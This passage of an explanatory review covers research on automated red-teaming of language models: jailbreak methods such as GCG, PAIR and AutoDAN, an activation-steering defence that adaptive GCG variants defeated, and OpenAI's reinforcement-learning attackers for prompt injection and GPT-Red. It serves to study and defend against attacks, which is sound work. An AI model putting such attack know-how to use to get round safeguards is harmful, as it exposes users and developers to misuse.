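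Average success rates over many prompts should vary less than results for single prompts. Even so, the mixed set's lead of five or six points in *TRIDENT* would be more convincing if it appeared consistently over several runs. Hu and colleagues' larger differences are less likely to be due to chance.

### Defences without jailbreak examples, and attackers that adapt

A defence may not need to train on a varied collection of jailbreaks. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) simulates the internal activations of a jailbroken model and learns to steer them back towards refusal, without using any jailbreak prompts in training. The researchers report consistent protection against GCG, PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz and an attack that puts examples of compliance in the prompt, with results comparable to those of earlier defences.

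The method addresses the coverage problem by varying the simulated activations, so it is not evidence that coverage is unnecessary. Two versions of GCG adapted to defeat the steering succeeded more often on Mistral-7B than ordinary GCG did. More generally, adaptive attacks have broken many published defences that had held up against existing attacks.

### How OpenAI uses automated attacks in training

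OpenAI has described a training loop similar to those in the research literature, mostly for prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that searches for exploitable weaknesses in the company's browser agent so that developers can fix them. TechInformed reported that the attacker had found a new class of attacks, and that OpenAI responded with an adversarially trained model and tighter safeguards. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

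In July 2026, OpenAI presented a more general system called GPT-Red. OpenAI says human testers cannot produce enough adversarial data, or varied enough data, to make models robust through training. OpenAI's internal attackers therefore generate attacks while a model is still in training. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), GPT-Red learns by self-play against several defending models. It earns reward for successful exploits, and the defenders earn reward for resisting them and completing their tasks.

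OpenAI gives diversity as one reason for automating attacks, but the reward it reports is for success. The range of scenarios and the changing defenders could encourage variety without a separate objective, as a target that was also learning did for Liu and colleagues. In 2024, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI explicitly rewarded attacks for differing from earlier attempts. It is unclear from these accounts whether GPT-Red has a similar reward.

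OpenAI says in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, that the model benefited from new robustness training against jailbreaks. The company repeated jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing to check that they no longer worked, and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The new rounds are the stronger test, although attackers from the same developer may share blind spots with the ones used in training.

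OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model and its training methods changed together, one cannot tell from these figures how much automated attacks contributed, or whether more varied attacks would have raised the refusal rate further.
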